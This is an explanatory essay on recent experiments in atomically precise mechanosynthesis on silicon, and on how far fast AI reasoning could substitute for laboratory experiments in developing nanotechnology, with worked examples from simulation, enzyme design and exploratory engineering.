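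Barrera and colleagues first used the tool to remove hydrogen from the silicon terrace, and it took the chosen atom in 27 of 28 trials. They set the voltage to zero and relied on movement alone. The hydrogen is about 2 eV more stable on the tool than on the silicon, but when the gap between them is wide, it must cross a barrier of about 1.2 eV to get there. They calculate that the barrier shrinks and disappears as the gap closes. The experimenter can therefore control where and when the reaction happens by moving the chip.

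### Building with carbon pairs

In May 2026 the company reported adding atoms as well. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed carbon pairs on a silicon terrace covered with hydrogen. They worked in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 K and followed the same steps each time:

1. They use voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the terrace, one on each side of a trough between rows. This leaves two silicon atoms with an unused bond each.
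2. They move a tool away from the building area and raise the voltage until its iodine cap comes off.
3. They line up the tool with the middle of the prepared site and set the voltage to zero.
4. They bring the two surfaces together, pull them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they repeat this, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time.
5. When the image changes, they move to a fresh tool and use it to inspect the site.

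According to their simulations, the upper carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms on the way in. On the way out, the carbon-germanium bond breaks. The carbon pair then tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, bridging the trough. The researchers can repeat the procedure next to the first pair, or on top of it, where the new carbon atoms join the old ones to form a chain of four.

These products were identified indirectly, because carbon and silicon can't be told apart by sight in the microscope's images. The used tool produces a different kind of image after it loses its carbon, and the change is not the same as when it accidentally picks up hydrogen. The mark on the terrace matches a simulated image of a carbon pair across a trough, and doesn't match known defects or other likely arrangements. Cowie and colleagues also cite the same structure made another way, from acetylene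 and ethylene, but that evidence comes from an unpublished manuscript by the same company.

The evidence for the four-carbon chain is less complete. Nobody had reported the structure before, and the simulated image contains a dark line that is missing from the real one. The researchers attribute the missing line to limited resolution. But the chain is more stable than the other arrangements they considered, by more than 2 eV, and the tool's image changes as expected when the tool gives up carbon.

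They recorded the success rate at each stage of building two four-carbon chains side by side:

| Stage | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

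If the stages are independent, multiplying their success rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X made of nine separate pairs of carbon atoms. If each placement succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a little over half of attempts at such a pattern would place every pair correctly on the first try. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 K.

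The last stage had the lowest success rate, and crowding may be part of the reason. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool sometimes bonds to the finished chain instead of its target, or that the new chain bonds to its neighbour. There were only 32 attempts, so the drop could partly be chance. But if crowding is the cause, it will be a bigger problem in a solid block, where every atom has close neighbours.

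In the experiments, the carbon nearly always moved from the tool to the silicon. The calculated bond energies would not have predicted such high yields. They were 5.20 eV for carbon's bond to the tool's germanium and 5.14 eV for its bond to silicon, so the carbon should, if anything, have stayed with the tool.

### Removing silicon atoms

The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), the company's June preprint, reports that it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials. Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. When it did donate carbon, the pair could settle in any of three arrangements. This limited the researchers to about five steps in a row when aiming for a particular structure, and they made some of their more elaborate products by chance. The hydrogen coating in the May experiments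 had left the carbon few other places to bond, so preparing the surface mattered as much as the tool did.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to remove silicon on purpose. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond holding the carbon pair from 5.21 to 5.49 eV, and they shortened the legs. The new tool pulled out a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 63 at 4 K and 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, though the true failure rate could still be almost 2 per cent. They carved an L-shaped hole by removing about ten atoms one after another. In another case, one operation left a stray silicon atom on the surface, which they removed in a further step.

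### What outsiders have checked

All of this evidence comes from one company. Everyone who wrote the June preprint works or has worked there. The company has filed patents on the methods and treats the underlying data as its property, though it will consider requests from academics. Outsiders can read the procedures and see selected images, but they cannot check how the company classified hundreds of trials.

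*Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), presented at a Canadian physics congress in June 2026, listed the company's December 2025 paper as submitted for peer review. In July, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) still described the carbon work as "pre-publication". As of early October, it appears that no journal had published either of the 2026 papers and no other laboratory had announced a replication. A replication would need the company's unusual molecules and its silicon chips, although its chemists have described how to make molecules of this kind.

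Most of the public reaction has come from people who already wanted the technology. Allis, a co-author, said in a post quoted by Future Timeline (2026) that he had worked on the theory for over 22 years. Biostasis, a cryonics site that hopes for molecular repair of frozen patients, describes the results as substantial support for Drexler. That claim is reasonable if the data hold up, because Smalley had said that a tool could not control a reaction precisely or let go of its atoms, and these tools do both. The results also weaken the objection, at least in a cold vacuum, that a tool reactive enough to build with carbon would destroy itself before it could be used.

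The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the factory would work at room temperature. Thermal wobble at 4 K is less than an eighth of what it is at room temperature. A barrier of 1.2 eV, like the one in the hydrogen experiment, would still be about 47 kT at room temperature, so heat alone would not necessarily set off that reaction too early. But the tool would sway more, and side reactions with lower barriers would speed up. The company also built on silicon, so it has not dealt with the problems that stopped Moriarty's work on diamond. Its carbon structures are short chains lying on a surface and are far from being a solid lattice.

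### The distance to a machine

The yields show how much more reliable the process would have to become. If each placement succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n placements all succeed with probability pⁿ. Half of the products will be flawless if

p = 2^(−1/n) ≈ 1 − 0.69/n

At 93 per cent, that happens after only ten placements. For a product that needs 1,750 placements, p has to be 99.96 per cent, or one failure in about 2,500, whereas the present rate for a single pair is one in 15. Those 1,750 carbon pairs would make a block of diamond less than 3 nanometres wide, with about a third as many atoms as a haemoglobin molecule. Building Drexler's 20-million-atom assembler from carbon pairs would take 10 million placements and require a failure rate of only about 7 in 100 million.

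Repairing mistakes would make the target easier to reach. At the present failure rate, builders could get half of their 1,750-placement blocks perfect if they detected and fixed 99.4 per cent of failures. The inverted microscope is well suited to detection because it takes an image after every step, but repair has barely begun. Removing a carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place would need another tool and is harder than removing a stray silicon atom.

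The present procedure is also slow, because each placement requires several images and a tunnelling microscope commonly needs minutes to make one. At ten minutes per placement, the 20-million-atom assembler would take about 190 years. Better automation could cut this greatly. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (September 2026) reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. At one placement a second, the assembler would take four months, which might be acceptable for a first machine. At the same rate, a single microscope would still need about 2,800 years to build a cubic micron of diamond, which is about the volume of a bacterium.

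Larger products would therefore need huge numbers of tools working at once, and the company has not demonstrated even two. Each tool also works only once, because nobody has found a way to reload it after it has transferred its carbon. Every placement therefore requires a fresh molecule that has landed the right way up.

The experiments don't bear on self-replication. Chemists make the tool molecules in flasks. The machine that uses them includes a vacuum chamber, a refrigeration system and a computer, and it cannot make any of its own parts.

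### Machines that assemble in solution

Chemists working in water already make tiny devices in enormous numbers. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a chemist mixes one long strand of DNA, typically about 7,000 letters, with about 200 short ones. Each short strand matches separate stretches of the long strand and pulls them together, so the long strand folds into a planned shape. One test tube can yield billions of copies. titotal lists spheres, cubes and flasks among the results, along with a DNA device that one team used against tumours in mice.

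These structures are much less precise and much softer than the carbon patterns. A DNA double helix is 2 nanometres wide, more than ten times the length of a carbon-carbon bond, and its strands separate when heated. DNA origami can hold ready-made molecules at planned positions, but it does not build a dense covalent solid. It also doesn't copy itself, because laboratories or cells make its strands.

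Other chemists have made moving machines from smaller molecules. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the designers of molecular lifts, muscles and axles. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, swings it to another site and releases it. Changes in the solution's acidity move the arm, so every arm in a flask gets the same signal. Researchers have also raced "nanocars", molecules with wheels, across metal surfaces. The fastest that titotal mentions reached 300 nanometres an hour, or about 2.6 millimetres a year.

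Drexler's original route would use soft machines like these to build the first hard ones. titotal doubts that a floppy biological arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope. The arm would be worse at positioning, and water would ruin CBN's uncapped tool, but billions of arms could work at the same time.

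## How far thinking can replace experiment

CBN's researchers had simulated their carbon-placing reaction in detail but still ran hundreds of trials to find out how well it worked. Commentators disagree about how much of that work a superintelligence could skip. Yudkowsky and Soares regard molecular engineering as mostly a problem of thinking, and they argue that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. titotal, who reviewed the earlier research on diamond, expects much less from fast thinking, because accurate simulation takes a lot of computing and laboratory work is slow.

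The two sides are partly discussing different AI systems. titotal limited his main analysis to the next decade or so and assumed that AI systems would not rapidly design far better ones, while Yudkowsky and Soares start from a superintelligence that already exists. But even a superintelligence would have to wait for some physical tests, so both sides need to estimate how many tests are unavoidable and how long each one takes.

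### How fast a machine could think

The figure of 10,000 comes from comparing transistors with neurons. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times, so transistors are at least ten million times faster. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. Dividing ten million by 1,000 gives 10,000.

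Only sequential operations matter for this comparison. A machine might need vast numbers of transistors for each neuron, but they would not slow it down if they all worked at once. Yudkowsky and Soares present the comparison as a lower bound on what physics allows, and they don't claim to know how much hardware a simulated neuron would need. No one knows how many sequential steps it takes to work out whether a neuron will fire, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it took many more than a thousand.

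Critics replied that an AI thinks far more slowly than its chips switch. For each word it writes, a present-day model has to fetch billions of stored numbers from memory, which takes much longer than flipping a transistor. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, estimated that real systems read a page in a couple of seconds and wrote one in perhaps 20, or 10 to 100 times human speed. Larger models had slowed these systems about as much as better chips had sped them up. The 10,000 figure therefore describes hardware someone might build for the purpose, and the systems Amodei described were at least a hundred times slower.

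If such a machine existed, it could do more than a year's worth of human thinking during a one-hour test, and nearly two centuries' worth during a week-long test. It would therefore make sense to do an enormous amount of thinking to avoid a single test.

### What simulation costs

Quantum mechanics describes chemistry extremely well, so in principle we could calculate the result of an experiment instead of running it. But electrons influence one another, so an exact calculation has to store a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. If a molecule has n places for an electron, each either filled or empty, there are 2ⁿ arrangements, and each extra place doubles the count.

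Adamantane, the ten-carbon cage in CBN's tools, has 132 places an electron can occupy in the simplest standard description, which gives about 5 × 10³⁹ arrangements. Chemists can leave out the innermost electrons and impossible arrangements, which cuts the number to around 10³², still far more than all the world's computers could store. A large, reliable quantum computer could avoid this exponential growth for many molecules, but nobody has yet built one as large as chemists would need.

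Chemists therefore approximate. The most widely used method, density functional theory, uses the density of electrons at each point in space to estimate how the electrons affect one another. Its computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms takes eight times as long. Drexler's smallest assembler has 20 million atoms. If a calculation on 100 atoms takes an hour, the same calculation on the assembler, with 200,000 times as many atoms, would take about 900 billion years. For a more accurate method that chemists use as a benchmark, computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms takes 128 times as long.

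Computing time is a large part of titotal's case. Good calculations can occupy a supercomputer for days or weeks, and he doesn't expect theory to make experiments unnecessary. One reader replied that a few weeks is not long for an AI that can wait. Designers also rarely need a quantum calculation of the whole machine. Electrons respond mainly to nearby atoms, so a chemist can apply quantum mechanics to a few hundred atoms around the reaction and treat the rest as balls joined by springs.

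Since titotal wrote in 2023, learned models have made simulation much faster. These are neural networks trained on the results of many quantum calculations to predict the forces on atoms directly. In 2025 Meta, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and others released a collection of more than 100 million quantum calculations, on systems of up to 350 atoms, which took about six billion processor-hours to produce. Networks trained on it give similar answers roughly 10,000 times faster than the quantum calculations, and their running time grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. If a quantum calculation on 100 atoms takes an hour, as assumed earlier, a network would now take about 20 hours to simulate a single snapshot of the 20-million-atom assembler.

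Simulating motion requires a new snapshot about every femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). Following the whole assembler for a microsecond, the time Drexler allows for one arm operation, would take a billion snapshots and more than two million years on that machine. Splitting the work among many processors would help, but chemists more often avoid the long simulation by calculating the energy barrier to a reaction and, from that, how often heat would carry the atoms over it.

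Accuracy has improved less than speed. A network that learns from approximate calculations inherits their errors, and it can make new ones on arrangements of atoms unlike those it trained on. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published a learned improvement to density functional theory itself. Its predictions of the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms came within about one kilocalorie per mole of the best values, the usual standard of chemical accuracy. An error of that size in a reaction's energy barrier still changes the predicted speed by a factor of five at room temperature. That hardly matters when a barrier is twice as high as it needs to be, but a designer choosing between two reactions with nearly equal barriers may still have to test them experimentally.

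The best-known machine-learning model in biology also depended on laboratory work. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, and Amodei points out that it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling. AlphaFold learned from around 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had determined over half a century. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable archive, since CBN has reported only hundreds of trials and keeps the data private.

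### Chaos, and how engineers avoid it

Some outcomes are unpredictable even with a perfect theory and unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, an initial error δ₀ grows exponentially, so the time before it reaches a size Δ that matters is

t = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ

where λ is the rate of growth. For molecules in a liquid, λ is of the order of one per picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Someone who knew every position to within a trillionth of a nanometre could follow the molecules for about 25 picoseconds before the errors reached a tenth of a nanometre. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only 7 picoseconds. This is why Amodei expects even a very powerful AI to see only slightly further ahead than people can in chaotic systems generally.

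Engineers rarely need predictions of that kind. They can easily calculate the pressure in a tyre without knowing where any particular air molecule will be a second from now. They can't predict the exact position of a tool's tip, but they can limit how far it strays by making the tool stiffer. Computer chips go further and restore every signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each step, so small errors disappear instead of growing.

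Chaos therefore limits forecasting much more than it limits design. It matters more to design when a machine has to work in an environment nobody designed, such as a patient's bloodstream or the open air. A factory sealed in a vacuum would avoid most of this problem, but its builders would first have to get through the stages of Drexler's route that use flexible molecules in liquid.

### The part that has to wait

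If Anyone Builds It's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* starts with the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour. The whole trip is only two and a half times faster, and no vehicle could make it more than three times faster.

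The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/k)

where f is the fraction of the project that stays at its old speed, k is the speed-up of everything else, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Take a ten-year project with one year of unavoidable experiments, so that f is 0.1. With thinking 10,000 times faster, the other nine years shrink to about eight hours, but the year of experiments remains and S is just under 10. With thinking only 100 times faster, S is 9.2. For a project like this, it makes almost no difference whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about 10,000.

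But the year of experiments could be shortened. The table assumes a year of 52 weekly tests, each of which could start only after the previous one finished. It then applies three improvements in turn, with thinking 10,000 times faster in every row.

| Improvement so far | Rounds in sequence | Time per round | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 1 week | 1 year | 10 |
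| Better-chosen tests | 26 | 1 week | 6 months | 20 |
| Several tests at once | 5 | 1 week | 5 weeks | 103 |
| Smaller, faster tests | 5 | 1 day | 5 days | 685 |

The speed of thinking matters again in the last row. At 100 times human speed, the nine years of thought would take 33 days, far longer than the tests, and the overall speed-up would be 96-fold.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways to make such improvements. One is to test many things at once and separate their effects afterwards. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds has a useful effect. An experimenter can number the compounds in binary, prepare ten mixed samples, one for each digit, and add each compound to the samples for the digits where its number has a 1. The samples that work show which digits of the useful compound's number are 1s, so ten simultaneous tests replace up to 1,000 individual ones. This decoding fails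 if compounds interfere with one another or several of them work, and the results then take more thought to interpret.

Another option is to replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a quick test is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority result of 25 tests will be right about 98 per cent of the time, provided their errors are independent. They may not be. In describing laboratory life, titotal gives the example of a colleague who has been unknowingly contaminating the samples, which could make all 25 tests wrong together.

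Heating a part can sometimes shorten a durability test. A part held in place by a barrier of 50 kT would fail about once in 16 years at room temperature. At 127 °C the same barrier is only 37.5 kT, and the part would fail about once every half hour. An engineer could therefore learn in an afternoon how long the part would last at room temperature, as long as the heat caused the same kind of failure and no new ones. When no such shortcut exists, the project must take at least as long as the test. If the project in the last row of the table had to end with a six-month durability test, its speed-up would fall from 685 to 19.

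An AI could also build better laboratory equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug it wants to test, or engineering bacteria that respond to radio signals so that nobody has to carry out its instructions by hand. They cite the Human Genome Project as a case where people kept removing bottlenecks. The project mapped most of the genome in its final two years and finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. This is good evidence that methods can improve quickly during a project, but the time saved was modest, since the whole effort still took thirteen years.

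titotal's reply to the general idea is that someone has to build the equipment first. A large automated laboratory would be a huge undertaking, and an AI trying to invent nanotechnology could not use nanotechnology to build it. Some problems also come to light only when people try things. Moriarty's team gave up on diamond because they couldn't keep their needle in good condition, and years of calculations on tool designs had not warned them of it.

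### What else limits the returns to intelligence

In his essay, Amodei treats intelligence as one input among several, as economists treat labour or land, and asks what limits its usefulness. The limits he lists include the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity, the laws and habits of human societies, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might mostly help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

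Dario Amodei expects AI to speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, because many lines of research can run in parallel. But he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because each round of experiments and hardware development takes time, and researchers need some minimum number of rounds to learn what they could not have deduced.

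Amodei's evidence that intelligence is often what is missing comes from cases like CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it derives from, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. A cleverer reader of the existing literature might have saved much of that time. But Amodei picked discoveries that succeeded, and experiments showed other clever ideas from those years to be wrong.

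One commenter on LessWrong's *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks were unavoidable. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to get round many of them eventually and thinks the open question is how fast.

His numbers are for biology, where researchers often have to wait for cells to grow or animals to age. A chemical bond forms in well under a billionth of a second, so the physics of mechanosynthesis imposes no comparable delay. CBN spends its time preparing chips, cooling them and taking images. Better equipment could shorten all of these steps, which makes the field more favourable to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than medicine is. But very few laboratories have working equipment for mechanosynthesis, while medicine has thousands of equipped laboratories.

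### Finding the answer in old data

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the data for a discovery often exist before anyone understands them. Their example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859, and Einstein's equations accounted for it exactly. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think a careful reasoner could have accepted the theory without waiting for Eddington and Dyson to measure the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse.

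They describe the wait for that test as eight years. Einstein predicted the bending of starlight in 1911, but his figure was off by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 1915, with the finished theory. An accurate measurement between those years would have contradicted his prediction.

The same kind of reasoning also went wrong with Mercury. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had attributed irregularities in the motion of Uranus to an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He then attributed irregularities in Mercury's orbit to another unseen planet, which others named Vulcan, but it does not exist. A better reasoner might have thought of relativity and seen how well it fitted. Without that idea, astronomers could test whether Vulcan existed only by looking for it, which they did for decades.

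People already think harder when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast programmers, who run unfinished software constantly and fix what breaks, with the builders of space probes, who try to get everything right before launch. That works partly because the builders have tested similar parts on the ground for years, but the first diamondoid arm would have no such history of testing.

A designer can also leave a question open and build something that works either way. Engineers did this with relativity in 1977, when they launched a test satellite for GPS with a clock correction they could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days, and the clock ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount. Covering both possibilities is easy for one question. But six independent questions with ten plausible answers each have a million combinations of answers, and one device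 that works for all of them is hard to design.

### Enzymes and automated laboratories

Enzyme design is a good test of how far calculation can replace laboratory work, because the calculations are difficult and the results are easy to measure. Chemists often test designs on the Kemp elimination, a one-step reaction in which a catalyst pulls a hydrogen off a small ring-shaped molecule and the ring opens. No natural enzyme is known to have evolved to catalyze it. Early computer designs were weak, and improving them took extensive laboratory work. In 2013 a Swiss-led team reported an enzyme with an efficiency of about 230,000 per molar per second, made by taking a computer design through seventeen rounds of mutation and screening.

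In 2025 Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported in Nature that they had designed efficient Kemp enzymes by computer, without screening large collections of mutants. They assembled new proteins from fragments of natural ones and used physical calculations to choose the amino acids. They made and tested about 70 initial designs, of which only a few had measurable activity. They then redesigned the promising ones by computer. The best new version reached an efficiency of 12,700 per molar per second, stayed folded above 85 °C, and differed from every known natural protein at more than 140 positions. Changing one more amino acid, at a position that earlier designers had considered essential, raised the efficiency above 100,000, about that of a typical natural enzyme.

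This reduced the experimental work from seventeen rounds of screening to a few small batches. Experiments were still needed because most of the first designs failed, and the calculations had not shown which ones would. The improvement at the position thought to be essential also suggests that chemists had misunderstood part of a very simple reaction. The enzyme from 2013 still completes more than twenty times as many reactions per second. A nanofactory would need many kinds of reaction, most of them harder to test.

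Another experiment reduced the waiting by using an automated laboratory. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5 had improved a recipe for making protein outside living cells. The model proposed batches of reactions, Ginkgo's robots ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 recipes and cut the cost of making one test protein by 40 per cent from the previous best. People still prepared and loaded materials.

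The project ran 36,000 reactions in only six successive rounds. If each reaction took four hours, running them one after another would take more than 16 years. The robots therefore removed nearly all of the waiting, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether good reasoning can make tests unnecessary. A simpler program with the same robots might also have found a cheaper recipe.

Both cases involve proteins, for which researchers already have large databases, cheap synthesis and standard tests. The cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that better thinking and better equipment can greatly reduce the time spent on experiments. Neither shows a new kind of machine working on the first attempt.

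### Estimating one technology at a time

In its July 2026 essay, Epoch AI proposed a way to make this argument more precise. A researcher would choose one technology and define it concretely, state assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. The assumptions might cover the number of AI workers, their speed and the equipment they control. For instance, each AI worker might be able to replace a human remote worker while running on a single high-end chip. The researcher could then change the assumptions and see how the estimate changed.

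Estimating what a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build could be useful even though nobody can model a superintelligence in detail. If they could build a nanofactory within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they probably could not, the estimate would at least show which obstacle stopped them, and people could argue about whether greater intelligence would remove it. Epoch AI contrasts this approach with forecasts of economic growth, which may be little help in predicting when a particular technology will arrive. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, for example, describes growth in three stages, from people working under AI direction to robot factories and finally nanotechnology, with physical labour eventually doubling in days or weeks.

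Epoch AI could think of only one public example, the work of Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without new breakthroughs. He asks in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* how much faster energy production could grow with better technology and plenty of robot labour.

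His solar panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with thin light-absorbing layers inside. It only has to last a year, because most panels in such a fast-growing economy would be new. At a sunny site, each square metre would deliver 40 watts on average, day and night. Making it would take 4.08 megajoules, which the panel would generate in about 28 hours. Including the energy needed to make wiring, overnight storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission line raises that time to 10.4 days. If nothing else limited growth, the system could double in about a week.

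The factories that make the panels also take energy to build. In a fast-growing system they are always young, so each has made few panels over which to spread its own energy cost. With λ as the growth rate per day, Binder's calculation comes down to

1/λ = 10.4 + 154λ

where the last term is the cost of the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 5.4 per cent a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time for building the factories and processing the materials raises this to 16. Over a range of designs and transport delays, the result stays between about ten days and a month.

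This is how quickly the system could copy itself once engineers had developed it. The estimate allows for "decades of engineering advances" beforehand, so it leaves out the development time that Epoch AI wants people to estimate. Some of that development requires experiments. Chemists have shown that one catalyst in the storage batteries works for hundreds of hours, but Binder's design needs it to last a year. A comment accompanying a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), argued that Binder's analyses show that such growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

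Binder also leaves atomically precise manufacturing out of his estimate. In a brief comment, he says nanotechnology that stored energy overnight and sent it long distances would face much the same costs as his solar grid and still take weeks to double. He could not rule out doubling in several days if it did everything locally.

An estimate of how long a nanofactory would take to develop would depend mainly on how many rounds of experiments have to follow one another and how long each round takes, and nobody knows either number. A thousand rounds would take 19 years at a week each, less than three years at a day each, and six weeks at an hour each.

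## What a design on paper can prove

In the main argument of *Nanosystems*, Drexler wanted to show that a certain kind of machine would work if built. He thought calculation could establish this long before anyone had the tools to build one. The argument didn't require him to know how many rounds of experiments a nanofactory would take. He called the method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science, and much of the case for technology far beyond biology depends on this method.

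### Claiming a minimum

Exploratory engineering, according to LessWrong's *Exploratory Engineering*, uses design to understand what a future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to make a product as ordinary engineering does. The engineer chooses parts that well-tested physics already describes, adds safety margins for whatever is uncertain, and calculates how the device would perform. If the calculation is right, a device that performs at least this well is possible.

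Drexler sets out the rules of exploratory engineering in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, and Phoenix quotes the main ones in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. An exploratory engineer rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or that needs a material stronger than those already known or described by accepted physical models. The aim is only "to describe lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices".

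Under these rules, it makes sense to choose parts that are easy to analyse, even if others would perform better. The computers in *Nanosystems* consist of tiny diamond rods that slide and block one another. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains that Drexler chose rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronics. In a less cautious study four years later, he and Merkle calculated that a more advanced computer would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation. This did not make the earlier estimate wrong, because Drexler had claimed only that computers could be at least as good as his rods.

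A single workable design can prove a lower bound on what technology can do, but an upper bound must cover every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. Upper bounds therefore usually have to come from general laws, as with Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* describes exploratory engineering as the study of the "ultimate limits" of future devices, which is more than Drexler claimed for it.

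The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, stressed that the method shows what can happen, not what will. He said it excludes designs for wormholes, because the physics behind them is too new, and predictions of good long-range weather forecasts, because those would need a scientific theory that nobody had. A molecular machine qualifies because it relies on mature physics. Szabo also said that no new discovery would invalidate Drexler's designs. That is too strong, since a design can obey every known law and still fail because its designer overlooked a consequence of those laws.

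### Rockets and satellites

Spaceflight is the method's best-known success. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out how fast a rocket could go. A rocket of mass m that throws a little exhaust of mass dm backwards at speed vₑ gains a speed of vₑ dm/m. Adding up these gains until the fuel runs out gives

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁)

where m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ the mass that remains at the end. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, of which 7.8 is the orbital speed and the rest makes up for gravity and air resistance on the way. Hydrogen burning in oxygen leaves the engine at about 4.4 kilometres per second, so the rocket must start out e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times heavier than it ends. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is around 12,000. No tank can hold 12,000 times its own weight, but 8.5 is within reach.

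A single-stage rocket can only just reach orbit. Fuel would make up 88 tonnes of a 100-tonne rocket, leaving 12 for everything else. If the tanks and engines weighed 15 per cent as much as the fuel, they would come to 13 tonnes, and the rocket could not reach orbit even without a payload. But a designer can split the rocket into two stages and drop the first when it is empty. Each stage then has to supply only 4.7 kilometres per second, and the rocket can carry 6 tonnes to orbit with tanks and engines that are just as heavy relative to the fuel. The conclusion that a rocket can reach orbit therefore holds even on a pessimistic assumption about weight.

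Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* quotes Drexler on why engineers could be confident about orbital flight so early. They understood the physics of rockets well and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, even though they lacked the expertise and metalworking techniques to build them.

The equation did not show when rockets would fly or which fuel would be used first. A rocket first reached space in 1944, 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and it burned alcohol. Hydrogen did not carry anything into orbit until 1963. Epoch AI also credits Tsiolkovsky with showing that solid fuels like gunpowder were not good enough. This was true of gunpowder, but chemists later developed solid fuels with exhaust speeds of around 2.5 kilometres per second, and in 1961 a multistage rocket that burned only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. Ruling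 out solid fuels in general would have required knowing about all of them, while the conclusion about hydrogen depended on only one fuel working.

Arthur C. Clarke used the same kind of reasoning for communications satellites in 1945. The time a satellite takes to go round the Earth depends only on the size of its orbit:

r³ = GMT²/4π²

Setting the period T to one rotation of the Earth gives a radius of about 42,200 kilometres, or 35,800 kilometres above the ground. A satellite at that height over the equator stays above the same spot. Three of them, evenly spaced, can reach everywhere up to about 72 degrees north and south. The first satellite went into such an orbit 19 years after Clarke described it. He had guessed it would take half a century, and he had imagined space stations whose crews would maintain the radio equipment. Transistors made the crews unnecessary. Clarke calculated the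 geometry correctly, but he had to guess the date and the hardware, and he got both wrong.

Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to illustrate its point and that a record including the failures might look much worse. Researchers have studied the record of technological forecasts more systematically, but most forecasts include a date, and Drexler's method does not supply one. A sound design is little help in predicting when a machine will be built, as Charles Babbage's second Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, shows. Babbage finished the drawings in 1849, and the Science Museum in London completed a working version of the calculating section in 1991. The museum corrected a few mistakes in the drawings and used parts no more precise than Victorian workshops could have made.

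### Feynman's 100 atoms

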